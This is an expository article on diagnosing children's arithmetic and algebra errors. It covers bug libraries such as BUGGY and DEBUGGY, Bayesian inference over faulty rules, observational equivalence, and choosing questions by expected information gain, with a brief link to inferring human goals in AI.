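# Inferring mistaken beliefs from errors, and what it teaches about inferring human goals

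## What it means to diagnose a mistaken belief

Error diagnosis means trying to infer the faulty rule or mistaken belief that led to a person's mistakes. For example, a child who answers 63 − 29 = 46, when the correct answer is 34, most likely subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, getting 9 − 3 = 6 in the units and 6 − 2 = 4 in the tens. Since the 1970s, psychologists and computer scientists have written programs that recover such rules from pupils' test papers, first in subtraction and later in algebra and computer programming. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face a related problem, because a system that learns what people want by watching what they do has to allow for their mistakes.

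The psychologist Ben-Zeev uses this sum to illustrate what researchers call the smaller-from-larger error. Anyone who has spotted the rule can predict the child's next answers, which should be 57 for 81 − 38 and 72 for 93 − 25. They can also predict which sums the child will get right. In 54 − 31, the upper digit is larger in both columns, so the faulty rule gives the correct answer, 23.

A cross in the margin beside 46 gives a teacher none of this. Children reach wrong answers to 63 − 29 by other rules too, and the cross looks the same each time. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list dozens of faulty ways to subtract, most of them to do with borrowing, the step that turns the 3 of 63 into 13 and the 6 into 5. Some children write 0 in any column where they ought to borrow. Others add the ten to the upper digit but never take the one away from the next column. Here is what each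 rule gives on four sums:

| Sum | Correct procedure | Smaller from larger | Zero instead of borrowing | Borrowing without taking one away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 40 | 44 |
| 81 − 38 | 43 | 57 | 50 | 53 |
| 93 − 25 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 78 |
| 54 − 31 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

Three children, each following a different one of these three faulty rules, would all score one out of four. Their marks would not distinguish them, though each needs a different lesson.

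Researchers looked for rules behind wrong answers before computers existed. Guy Buswell published a numbered list of pupils' bad habits in arithmetic in 1926, and the psychologist William Brownell studied children's errors in the decades after. Brown and VanLehn credit both with finding the kind of systematic error that their own programs later found dozens of. In *A Diagnostic Study in Arithmetic*, Hayes (1928) used scores from 745 pupils in Craven County, North Carolina, which showed that the fourth grade was five months behind the norm, but not why. To find out, she had ninety children work aloud, one at a time, and noted what they did. Some subtracted the upper number from the lower, a habit that would explain an answer she had already found on the written papers, 16 − 9 = 13.

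### Slips, bugs and misconceptions

The answer 46 could come about in more than one way, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

The child may have slipped. A slip is an unsystematic error made by someone who has the right knowledge. In this case, the child knows how to borrow but lost track for a moment and wrote down the result of 9 − 3. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, gives 7 − 3 = 5 as a typical slip and notes that experts slip too, which is why most researchers attribute slips to noise in the mind rather than to a gap in learning. If 46 was a slip, the child will probably get the next borrowing problem right, and any new error may be unrelated to the first.

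The child may instead have a bug, a precisely defined faulty variation of a correct procedure that reproduces the child's wrong answers. The term comes from computer programming. To say that a child has a certain bug is to predict both which sums will go wrong and which digits the child will write. Brown and VanLehn would not attribute a bug to a child until it generated the child's answers to an entire test, which makes it hard to mistake chance errors for a rule.

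Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, show how small the fault behind an error can be. They write subtraction as a set of rules, each with conditions and an action. The correct rule for finishing a column is roughly that if one digit is above another, and the upper digit is at least as large as the lower, the child writes the difference. Without the condition about which digit is above, the rule applies to any two digits, even when the smaller one is on top. This one missing condition is enough to produce the smaller-from-larger bug, because a child who follows the shortened rule never meets a column that calls for borrowing and so never uses the borrowing steps.

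A misconception is a mistaken belief about the subject matter, which may or may not cause a bug. The child might believe that subtraction always means taking the smaller number from the larger, so that "3 − 9" is just an odd way of writing 9 − 3. Langley and colleagues distinguish misconceptions from bugs by what would correct them. A bug is a fault in a procedure, so editing the procedure removes it, but a child could learn to borrow by rote and still have the misconception.

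Researchers have not always distinguished systematic errors from mistaken beliefs. VanLehn at one point describes bugs as small, local misconceptions, but a few pages later he says that a bug is only a notation for a systematic error and explains nothing. The second statement is safer. He also reports that most pupils treat written arithmetic as arbitrary symbol-pushing, and a child who thinks of it that way may have no beliefs about subtraction. Such a child may write 6 in the units column just because something has to go there.

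A mistaken belief should show up in more places than a faulty routine does, which can help distinguish the two. A pupil who thinks that the smaller number is always subtracted from the larger should go wrong in mental arithmetic too, where there are no columns. Eedi's *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?*, a post by an online mathematics platform, describes how staff labelled 36,000 wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the misconception that each might reveal. They found the label "subtracts the smallest number from the largest" in questions on mental subtraction, decimals and even division. This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels record what staff think a wrong option means and don't show whether the same pupils make the error in each topic.

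Slips, bugs and misconceptions don't cover every wrong answer. A child who has learnt 13 − 9 as 5 will follow the subtraction procedure correctly, write 63 − 29 = 35, and make the same error the next time. *Arithmetic drills and review on a computer-based teletype*, an early account of teaching by computer, reports that Buswell attributed 93 percent of the errors fourth- to sixth-grade pupils made in long division to number facts they had not mastered, and the rest to the process. Anyone looking for faulty rules is therefore likely to find many errors that no such rule explains.

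### From answers back to causes

Diagnosing a child's arithmetic errors is one case of a general problem, inferring a hidden cause from data. Here the hidden cause is whatever is in the child's head. The inference relies on a forward model, which specifies what each possible cause would produce. The table above is a small forward model, with each column listing the answers that one rule produces. Diagnosis starts from a child's answers and looks for the column that matches them. BUGGY, the program that began computer diagnosis of subtraction, used a much larger forward model of the same sort.

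If children never slipped, it would be enough to look for an exact match. Since they do, a diagnostician has to weigh causes that fit the answers well against causes that fit them badly but are more common to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the weights. For a hypothesis *h* about the cause and data *d*:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

P(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(*d* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of getting exactly these data if the hypothesis is true, and it comes from the forward model. P(*h* | *d*) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. The denominator, P(*d*), is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses on the list, and it only makes the posteriors add up to one. A rule left off the list therefore gets no posterior probability, however well it would have fit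 the data.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one child in ten has the smaller-from-larger bug and the other nine know how to subtract. Each child has a 90 percent chance of writing the answer that their procedure gives, and a 1 percent chance of writing any particular other answer. Now a child writes 46 for 63 − 29. Prior times likelihood is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the bug and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a slip by a child who knows how to subtract. Before the answer, the bug was one-ninth as probable as knowing how to subtract. It is now ten times as probable as a slip, with a posterior of about 91 percent.

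If the same child then writes 57 for 81 − 38, the likelihoods favour the bug by another factor of ninety (assuming that one slip does not make the next more likely), and the posterior passes 99.8 percent. If the child writes 23 for 54 − 31, the posterior does not change, because both hypotheses gave that answer a probability of 0.9. A teacher could set a hundred such sums and learn nothing about which hypothesis is true.

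Hypotheses that predict the same data are observationally equivalent. Whether two hypotheses are equivalent depends on the data collected, and sometimes on a single subtraction problem. On 61 − 26, a child who takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column writes 45. So does a child who borrows without taking one away from the tens column, since 11 − 6 equals 6 − 1. The likelihoods are equal, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule and the prior alone decides between the two bugs. Langley and colleagues give frequencies for the most common bugs, including 124 for smaller-from-larger and 22 for borrowing without taking one away. On those figures, and considering only these two bugs, a diagnostician would say "smaller from larger" with 85 percent confidence, based entirely on how often other children showed each bug.

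Here the remedy is simple, because the problem 63 − 29 distinguishes the two bugs. Other ambiguities are harder to resolve. A hidden quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would determine it uniquely, that is, if no two of its possible values predict the same data. A child's procedure, out of the four in the table, is identifiable from written answers if the test includes problems like 63 − 29, but the belief behind the procedure may not be. For example, one child might think that the order of the digits makes no difference in subtraction, while another thinks that the rules require the larger digit to go first. Both write 46, 57 and 72, and their answers would match on any further problems, so more written answers can't tell them apart. The teacher might be able to do so by asking each child whether 3 − 9 and 9 − 3 mean the same thing.

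### When the goal is hidden as well

The diagnostician knows that 63 − 29 is 34, and so can see that the child's answer of 46 is a mistake. The diagnostician also assumes that the child is trying to get the sum right. Both of these are easy to overlook, but together they leave the child's belief as the main thing to find.

Suppose the assumption about the aim is wrong, and a child who can subtract correctly wants above all to fill in the page and go outside. Langley and colleagues break solutions down into elementary steps, and in their scheme the correct solution of 93 − 25 takes seven steps while the smaller-from-larger solution takes three. The child might well write 72 because it is quicker. The worksheet would then have the same answers as a confused child's, but no mistaken belief would have caused them, and a lesson on borrowing would not help.

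Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour distinguish an agent's reward function from its planner. A reward function is a formal statement of what the agent wants, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. In this example, the confused child has a reward function that favours correct answers but a faulty planner, while the impatient child has a sound planner and a reward function that favours finishing early.

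A teacher can usually tell these children apart, or at least make a sensible guess, because everyone involved knows what a subtraction test is for. Outside the classroom, a person's goal is often less clear. Consider someone who never starts paying into a pension. They may care more about money now than about money in thirty years, in which case not saving serves their goal. They may be acting against their goal because they wrongly believe that the state will provide. Or they may want to save, know that they should, and put it off every month because their reasoning or resolve fails. Their bank statements would be the same in all three cases, but an AI system trying to help them would have to do something different in each, with no answer key to show what they should have done. An impossibility theorem shows that no amount of behavioural data can separate goals from mistakes without some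 assumption about the person.

Error diagnosis and goal inference have the same form, but more is hidden in goal inference. In error diagnosis, the right answer is known and the belief is hidden. In goal inference, the person's goal, beliefs and quality of reasoning are all hidden, and a wrong guess about one can be offset by changing the guess about another. Fifty years of work on children's sums is therefore a useful test case, though its failures are stronger evidence than its successes. If diagnosticians could not recover a belief even with the answer key, there is little reason to expect the same kind of data to do better without it. How much their successes depended on the key is still an open question.

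## Matching wrong answers to faulty procedures: BUGGY and DEBUGGY

The first programs to recover faulty rules from pupils' answers grew out of cases in which teachers could tell that a child's answers were wrong but not how the child had reached them. One boy's teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, researchers at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, thought so too until they noticed how many 1s he wrote. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) explain in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* that whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one.

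For 2975 + 1828 he therefore wrote 3191. The units added up to 13, so he wrote 1. The tens added up to 9. The hundreds added up to 17, so he wrote 1 again, and the thousands added up to 3. He multiplied in the same way and got 24 for 68 × 46, taking the 4 from 8 × 6 = 48 and the 2 from 6 × 4 = 24. The addition came from a word problem about a family's journey. He had understood the problem, but his teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

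### Procedural networks

The boy made errors in three kinds of work because he used the same faulty step in all of them. To capture this, Brown and Burton represented a skill as a procedural network, a set of small procedures linked to show which ones use which. Each procedure has a purpose and at least one method for achieving it. In subtraction, the top procedure subtracts one whole number from another. It uses one procedure to set out the problem and another to work through the columns. The column procedure uses a borrowing procedure, which uses others, including one that crosses out a 0 and writes 9 in its place. The breakdown stops at abilities the researchers took for granted, such as recognising a digit or telling left from right.

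To make a bug, they replaced one of these procedures with a faulty variant and left the rest unchanged. On average, their network had two or three faulty variants for each correct procedure. The altered network still runs, so a computer can use it to work out what a child with that bug would write for any sum.

Take the bug called "borrow from zero". A child who needs to borrow from a column with a 0 at the top should change the 0 to 9 and then take one from the next column to the left. With this bug, the child changes the 0 to 9 and stops there. The prediction for each digit follows:

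| Sum | Units | Tens | Hundreds | Predicted answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 − 45 | 13 − 5 = 8 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 1 | 158 | 58 |
| 306 − 187 | 16 − 7 = 9 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 219 | 119 |
| 500 − 123 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 477 | 377 |
| 352 − 128 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 224 | 224 |

In the last sum the child borrows from a 5, so the child never uses the faulty variant. A child who merely found zeros confusing would probably get the other three wrong, but would have no reason to write exactly 158, 219 and 477.

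A single subtraction problem can distinguish many bugs in this way. Brown and colleagues list more than twenty wrong answers that their network produced for 15300 − 9522 (correct answer 5778). A child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 14222, and one who writes 0 wherever a column requires borrowing gets 10000.

### When a bug counts as found

It is easy to find a wrong rule that fits a few answers. Brown and colleagues built a game, also called BUGGY, around their network. The computer played a pupil with a bug, and teachers chose sums for it to answer. One team saw the pupil answer 17 + 5 with 13, then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, which gave 15 and 23. They decided the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit within each column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. This rule gives all three answers, but it gives 51 for 21 + 39, and the pupil answered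 15. The pupil was adding all the digits, regardless of column.

The team found out because players had to prove they had found the bug by giving the pupil's answers to five new sums, not just by describing it. Usually the bug would produce wrong answers to three of the sums and right answers to the other two. If the team had been teaching a real child, they might have started a lesson on carrying.

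With real pupils, the researchers had only a test paper and could not ask for more answers. They considered a child's errors explained if putting one or more bugs into the network reproduced them. Brown and VanLehn later described this whole-test standard, but in practice the programs had to relax it because a child with a consistent bug can still make careless mistakes.

Brown and Burton gave BUGGY a library of 55 bugs and all the pairs of those bugs. *Student Modelling* (VanLehn, 1987), a review of programs that infer what a pupil knows, describes how BUGGY searched them. Before any pupil took the test, the program worked the first problem with every bug and every pair, and grouped together those that gave the same answer. It then divided each group by the answers to the second problem, and so on through the test. This produced a decision tree, and if the problems were well chosen, each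 path ended at a single diagnosis. To diagnose a pupil, the program followed the branches that matched the pupil's answers. One careless mistake by the pupil would have sent it down the wrong branch, so it searched for a path that required assuming as few such mistakes as possible.

### What BUGGY found in 1,300 pupils

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, report using the network to diagnose 1,300 pupils from about 20,000 test items, or around fifteen per pupil. Collins (1978), in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning*, reports that about 40 percent of the pupils, who were in the fourth to sixth grades, used essentially correct procedures. Another 40 percent made systematic errors, and the remaining 20 percent made errors in which the program found no pattern.

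That is roughly 520 pupils with systematic errors and 260 without a diagnosis, so BUGGY found a pattern in about two-thirds of the children who had something wrong with their subtraction. Collins does not divide the 520 into pupils with one bug and pupils with several. The three commonest entries on the list accounted for 195 of the 1,300:

- Borrowing from zero as in the table above: 107 pupils.
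- Taking the smaller digit from the larger: 54 pupils.
- Writing N for 0 − N and also skipping over a zero when borrowing: 34 pupils.

The last of these is a compound bug. A child who has it answers 204 − 25 with 129. The child borrows from the 2 in the hundreds column for the units column, then copies down the 2 of 25 in the tens column.

The 20 percent is harder to interpret. Some of these pupils may have been guessing or careless, while others may have followed a rule that was not in the library or changed rules halfway through the test. A program that compares answers with a fixed list of bugs cannot distinguish these cases. Brown and Burton's experience with the boy who wrote carried digits suggests that at least some pupils whose answers look random are following a consistent procedure.

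The frequencies also matter for choosing the priors that Bayes' rule needs. In Collins's figures, borrowing from zero is twice as common as smaller-from-larger. In the later counts that Langley and colleagues reproduce, smaller-from-larger is at 124 and borrowing from zero at only 15. The pupils may have been at a different stage in their schooling, or the researchers may have counted differently. Either way, a diagnostician who applied priors from one group of children to the other would start by favouring the wrong bug.

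### How DEBUGGY built its diagnoses

BUGGY could check for at most two bugs at once. When Burton went through pupils' work by hand, he found that some pupils had four. He designed DEBUGGY, which he described in 1982, to diagnose combinations of up to four or five bugs without working out every combination in advance.

An invented pupil shows how it works. The pupil answers six sums, and the other columns give the answers that various hypotheses predict:

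| Sum | Pupil's answer | 0 − N = N | Borrowing without taking one away | Smaller from larger | 0 − N = N plus borrowing without taking one away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 − 21 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 50 − 23 | 33 | 33 | 37 | 33 | 33 |
| 62 − 44 | 28 | 18 | 28 | 22 | 28 |
| 81 − 35 | 56 | 46 | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| 70 − 46 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 36 | 36 |
| 93 − 57 | 45 | 36 | 46 | 44 | 46 |
| Answers matched | | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

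DEBUGGY begins by collecting every bug that reproduces at least one of the pupil's wrong answers, even if it fails to predict other answers. All three single bugs in the table would qualify. This step typically leaves about ten bugs.

Next the program pairs the surviving candidates with each other and works the test again with each pair. VanLehn estimates that ten candidates lead to about a hundred pairs. DEBUGGY also pairs the candidates with bugs from a stored list of those that are hard to spot because other bugs cover them up. Burton called this problem "hiding", according to Scott (1995). These extra pairs bring the number of hypotheses to perhaps two hundred.

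The program then compares each hypothesis with the pupil's answers and keeps the best ones. In the example, the pair in the last column matches five of the six answers, while no single bug matches more than three. Adding smaller-from-larger to borrowing without taking one away would gain nothing, because a child who always subtracts the smaller digit never borrows. DEBUGGY combines the best hypotheses again into larger sets, and stops when another round no longer improves the match.

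The pupil's 45 for 93 − 57 still doesn't fit, because the pair of bugs predicts 46. The simplest explanation is that the pupil slipped on 13 − 7. If the program required a perfect match, it would have to reject a diagnosis that accounts for every other answer, or look for a third bug to explain a single wrong digit.

However, the best match may still be a poor one, since some hypothesis will be nearest even if the pupil wrote digits at random. DEBUGGY therefore gave no diagnosis when it could not match a pupil's answers well enough. Too strict a threshold misses children who have real bugs but also make slips, while too loose a threshold attributes bugs to children who were only careless.

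### Why the hypotheses multiply

DEBUGGY's roundabout procedure was necessary because of the number of possible combinations. If a library holds *n* bugs and a pupil has *k* of them, the number of possible sets is *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!). For BUGGY's 55 bugs and for the 104 that VanLehn reports in DEBUGGY's library, this gives:

| Bugs held at the same time | Sets from 55 bugs | Sets from 104 bugs |
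|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 104 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 5,356 |
| 3 | 26,235 | 182,104 |
| 4 | 341,055 | 4,598,126 |

VanLehn counts about nine million sets of four bugs from BUGGY's library, because he treats the same bugs in a different order as a different set. He estimates that a decision tree covering all these sets would have trillions of nodes. It is hard to save work by predicting each bug's errors separately and adding them up, because one bug can stop a child from reaching the step where another would show.

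Building up from promising candidates, as DEBUGGY does, avoids most of this work but doesn't guarantee the best answer. Two bugs that each look unpromising alone could together fit a student's answers perfectly, and the program might never pair them. The stored list of easily hidden bugs was a patch for cases that Burton knew about.

The large number of sets is also a statistical problem. With millions of hypotheses and only fifteen sums, some combination is more likely to fit a pupil's answers by luck, especially if the program can attribute a few answers to slips. Reducing this risk takes more or better sums rather than a faster computer. Burton's interactive version, IDEBUGGY, tried to choose each new sum so that the remaining hypotheses would all give different answers to it. VanLehn writes that this could reach the same accuracy with many fewer sums, though pupils sometimes had to wait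 too long for the next one.

Derek Sleeman's Leeds Modelling System faced the same difficulty in algebra. It contained correct rules for solving equations and mal-rules, which are incorrect rules that replace correct ones. It had only the equation and the pupil's final answer, and it searched for a combination of rules that led from one to the other. For example, a pupil solving 3x + 6 = 18 may move the 6 to the other side without changing its sign, which gives 3x = 24 and x = 8 instead of the correct answer, 4. From x = 8, the program can infer that the pupil used this mal-rule and then divided correctly.

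A pupil may apply each algebra rule correctly or use one of several faulty versions of it, called mal-rules. With six rules and two mal-rules for each, the pupil has three options per rule, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations. Adding a third mal-rule for each raises the total to 4⁶ = 4,096. The more errors a researcher catalogues, the more combinations the program has to tell apart.

### What a bug library leaves out

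Researchers later compiled catalogues of 76 bugs in subtraction, 68 in adding fractions and 57 in arithmetic with signed numbers. DEBUGGY's library has 104 subtraction bugs, and neither subtraction list covers every way a child can go wrong. Researchers added bugs to these libraries after someone noticed them. VanLehn says the 104 came from analysing several thousand subtraction tests by hand, and that researchers could also take bugs from older books, such as Buswell's list of bad habits, or from a theory that predicted them.

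A program can't diagnose a bug that is missing from its library. Making no diagnosis would be fairly harmless, but VanLehn warns that the program may instead fit the pupil's answers with some combination of bugs that are in the library, and completely misdiagnose the pupil.

Suppose the bug 0 − N = N were missing in the example above. Smaller-from-larger would still match three of the pupil's six answers, including both sums with a zero at the top. On a test mostly of such sums, it would look like an excellent diagnosis. A teacher who believed it would expect the pupil to answer 62 − 44 with 22, but the pupil writes 28.

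There is evidence that this happened to real pupils. Repair Theory, an account of where bugs come from, predicted some bugs that were missing from DEBUGGY's library. VanLehn reports that when researchers added these bugs and reanalysed the tests, the new bugs fitted some pupils' answers much better. The earlier diagnoses of those pupils had presumably been the closest matches in the library at the time.

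Adding bugs to the list does not help if the network leaves out the part of the skill where the error occurs. Brown and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes 9s that look like 7s and then misreads them. A network that starts after the pupil has copied out the sum has no procedure for copying, so the program would have to attribute the error to the pupil's arithmetic.

The assumed goal can be wrong too. Burton and Brown also built West, a program that coached children through a board game in which players combined three numbers to make each move. West compared a child's moves with an expert's to see which skills the child had or lacked. For some children, the comparison suggested that they both had and lacked the same skill. VanLehn explains that some of these children did not care about winning and just wanted to bump their opponents as often as possible. West therefore analysed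 the whole game again under each aim on a list of possible aims and checked whether the contradictions went away. This list had the same weakness as a library of bugs, because a child whose aim was not on it would still look confused.

In *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, Brown and VanLehn call their own catalogue an "extensional, ad hoc theory". It is extensional because it explains errors by listing the bugs that combine to produce them, and ad hoc because the researchers deliberately described those bugs in the most flexible language they could find. That flexibility helped them record whatever children did, but it also meant that hardly any behaviour could count against the theory, since a researcher who found a new systematic error could write a new bug for it.

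### Building bugs from smaller parts

If no list of bugs is complete, a program might do better to construct bugs as it goes. Richard Young and Tim O'Shea partly did this by writing subtraction as a set of separate rules and deleting one or two at a time. Langley and colleagues note that deleting rules reproduced many of the common bugs, but that Young and O'Shea had to add faulty rules by hand to get others, so they again relied on something like a list of bugs.

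Sleeman, Hirsh and colleagues looked for ways to add the missing entries for algebra automatically. Their paper *Extending Domain Theories* (1990) compares two programs, INFER* and MALGEN, on work from pupils at two Scottish schools. MALGEN makes small changes to existing rules to produce possible new ones, then uses tests to remove the unreasonable ones. This filter matters because most changes produce rules no pupil would use.

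Pat Langley and Stellan Ohlsson's ACM (Automated Cognitive Modeler) builds bugs from seven elementary steps instead of starting with ready-made ones. These steps include adding ten to a digit, reducing a digit by one, writing the difference between two digits and moving to the next column. ACM assumes that a child with a bug uses these same steps but at the wrong times, so it has to work out when the child uses each one.

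Given a problem and a pupil's answer, ACM first searches for sequences of steps that would produce that answer. It abandons a sequence as soon as the sequence produces a digit that differs from the pupil's. It also ignores sequences more than one step longer than the correct solution, because faulty methods are usually shorter than correct ones. For 885 − 297 = 612, it finds only one sequence, in which the pupil takes 5 from 7, 8 from 9 and 2 from 8.

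The program then compares the steps in the sequence with steps that the pupil could have taken at the same points but did not. For example, the pupil subtracted 5 from 7, not 7 from 5. ACM searches for a condition that separates the steps taken from those not taken, and chooses between candidates using the chi-squared statistic, a measure of how strongly two things go together. "The first digit is above the second" separates the steps poorly, since the 7 and the 9 were both in the lower row. "The first digit is greater than the second" separates them well. ACM adds this condition to its rule for finding differences and moves on to the next sum, where the improved rule leaves fewer sequences to search. ACM has now more or less reconstructed the smaller-from-larger bug without having it in a library.

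By VanLehn's formula, such a program can represent about *A* × 2^*P* bugs, where *A* is the number of possible steps and *P* is the number of possible conditions, each of which a rule may include or leave out. Seven steps and ten conditions would allow 7,168 bugs, compared with DEBUGGY's 104. But VanLehn points out that the program then needs more of the pupil's work to decide between them.

ACM also has to search for the steps, which a bug library makes unnecessary. Langley and colleagues estimate that a four-column sum would take over eleven days if the program considered every possible step at each point. They cut this to just over a minute by ruling out steps that seemed psychologically implausible. One of these was reducing a digit in the bottom row, but VanLehn had found a bug in which pupils did exactly that. ACM could not model those pupils, just as a program that relies on a bug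 library cannot model a bug missing from the library.

To test ACM, Langley and colleagues worked out the answers that pupils with each of the most common subtraction bugs would give to twenty problems if they made no careless slips. ACM produced a plausible set of rules for every bug. This shows that it could rediscover known bugs from answers free of slips. The researchers had not yet tried it on real pupils' subtraction, where a slip could lead it to infer steps that the child never took.

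## Different misconceptions that give the same answers

Even a complete library of bugs would leave some pupils misdiagnosed, because different bugs can produce the same wrong answer. Brown and colleagues give the example of a boy called Max, who answers 437 − 284 with 253 instead of 153. His instructor tells him that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 in the hundreds place when he borrowed. That mistake would give 253, but Max never borrows. He takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so he has no idea what the instructor means and feels that he must be very stupid. The instructor's help makes no difference to Max's work, and the instructor also comes to think that Max is stupid.

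### Two bugs behind one answer

The sum 50 − 23 is ambiguous in a similar way. The correct answer is 27. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 3 in both columns and writes 33. So does a child who borrows correctly elsewhere but writes N whenever a column calls for 0 − N. A third child might know how to subtract and write 33 by a slip. With invented priors for these three explanations, Bayes' rule gives:

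| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of 33 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller from larger | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.711 |
| N for 0 − N | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.284 |
| Correct knowledge and a slip | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The answer 33 almost rules out a slip, but it does not help decide between the two bugs. Smaller-from-larger was two and a half times as probable as the other bug before the child wrote 33, and it still is. More problems of the same kind would not help either, because the two bugs give the same answer to 70 − 46, 80 − 35 and every other two-digit subtraction problem with a zero at the top of the units column.

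The two bugs give different answers to 52 − 27. A child with the second bug borrows correctly, because the problem contains no zero, and writes 25. A child with smaller-from-larger writes 35. If the child writes 35, the posterior for smaller-from-larger rises above 99 percent. If the child writes 25, the posterior for the second bug rises only to about 96 percent, because a child who knows how to subtract would also write 25.

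### The limit on guessing from one answer

Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, state the problem formally for school algebra. Let *x* be a question, *y* a pupil's wrong answer and T*ₖ*(*x*) the answer that faulty rule *k* gives to *x*. The rules that could explain the answer form an equivalence class:

E(*x*, *y*) = {*k* : T*ₖ*(*x*) = *y*}

If the class contains two or more rules, they are observationally equivalent for this answer, meaning that the answer can't distinguish between them. Xu and Yu call this an algebraic collision.

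A collision limits how well anyone can do. Write π*ₖ* for the posterior probability of explanation *k*, counting a slip as one of the explanations, and π_max for the largest of these. Then for any method of diagnosis that uses only the question and the answer:

P(wrong diagnosis) ≥ 1 − π_max

A diagnostician is right most often by always naming the most probable explanation. If the diagnostician names explanation *k* with probability *qₖ*, the chance of being right is the sum of *qₖ*π*ₖ* over all the explanations. This sum is a weighted average of the posteriors, so it cannot exceed the largest posterior. For a child who writes 33 for 50 − 23, the best strategy is to always name "smaller from larger", which is wrong 29 percent of the time.

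Even the best guess is less accurate when the rules that give the same answers are equally common. If two such rules are equally probable and a slip has a posterior probability of 10 percent, each rule has a posterior probability of 45 percent, so the best guess will be wrong 55 percent of the time.

It is tempting to think that a cleverer diagnostician could get below this limit by studying the answer for longer. Xu and Yu prove otherwise, with language models in mind that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Let *Z* be the true explanation and *C* the chain of reasoning. If the model has only the question and the answer to go on, then

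I(*Z*; *C* | *x*, *y*) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Two children who write 33 for different reasons give the model exactly the same input. Any given chain of reasoning is therefore as likely for one child as for the other, and reading it cannot help anyone tell them apart.

Reasoning can still help, because the limit applies to an ideal diagnostician who has thought of both bugs and knows how common they are. A teacher or a model that has thought of only one may do much worse, and further thought might bring the second to mind. The limit also stops applying once the diagnostician has other evidence from the pupil, such as earlier homework, written working or the answer to another question.

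Xu and Yu's main example is (−2)². The correct answer is 4, but a pupil writes −4. The pupil may have ignored the brackets and worked out −(2²), or may have multiplied by the exponent instead of raising to it, giving −2 × 2. The choice of the next question matters:

| Question | Correct answer | Ignoring the brackets | Multiplying by the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2)² | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| (−3)² | 9 | −9 | −6 |
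| (−2)³ | −8 | −8 | −6 |

The question (−3)² separates all three. A pupil who ignores the brackets gets (−2)³ right, as with every odd exponent, so a teacher who asked that question might conclude that the first error was a slip.

For (−*a*)*ⁿ* with positive whole numbers, the two faulty rules agree when *a*^(*n*−1) = *n*. If the exponent is 2 or more, the only solution is *a* = 2 and *n* = 2, so the teacher has picked the one ambiguous case, though it is a natural one for a first exercise. Small numbers can also make other errors give the same answer. The solution of (2*x* − 1)/3 − 1 = (*x* + 2)/3 is 6. A pupil who multiplies through by 3 but forgets the 1 standing alone gets 4, and so does a pupil who moves the other 1 across the equals sign without changing its sign. Xu and Yu tried 54 versions of this equation with small numbers, and these two errors gave the same answer in 12 of them.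 They had no data on how often pupils who hold one of the rules meet such questions, so the practical size of the problem is unknown.

### Choosing the next question

People are not naturally good at choosing questions that distinguish between hypotheses. Brown and colleagues describe a student teacher playing the BUGGY game who decided that the simulated pupil added two numbers by writing the bottom number after the top one. He tested this with more sums, but all of them had the shorter number at the bottom, and every answer fitted. When the game asked him to predict the pupil's answer to 8 + 12, he said 812. The pupil answered 128, because its bug was to write a single-digit number after the other number, whether the single digit was at the top or the bottom. Brown and colleagues advise teachers to keep at least two hypotheses in mind and to set problems on which they differ.

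A program can make this choice by calculating the expected information gain of each question, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For explanations with probabilities *pₖ*, it is

H = −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*

in units called bits. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain and one bit when two are equally probable. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

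For the child who wrote 33, the three posteriors in the first table have an entropy of 0.90 bits. Suppose the next question is 52 − 27, and that a child gives the answer their procedure produces 90 percent of the time and each of ten other answers 1 percent of the time. The possible outcomes are:

| Answer to 52 − 27 | Probability | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.643 | 0.04 bits |
| 25 | 0.267 | 0.29 bits |
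| Anything else | 0.090 | 0.90 bits |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.19 bits, so the expected information gain is about 0.72 bits. The same calculation for 70 − 46, where both bugs give 36 and the correct answer is 24, comes to 0.03 bits. Asking 52 − 27 lowers the chance that the best guess is wrong from 29 percent to 4 percent. The chance stays at 29 percent with 70 − 46, because smaller-from-larger would remain the most probable explanation whatever the answer. An answer of 24 would only return the three probabilities to their starting values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

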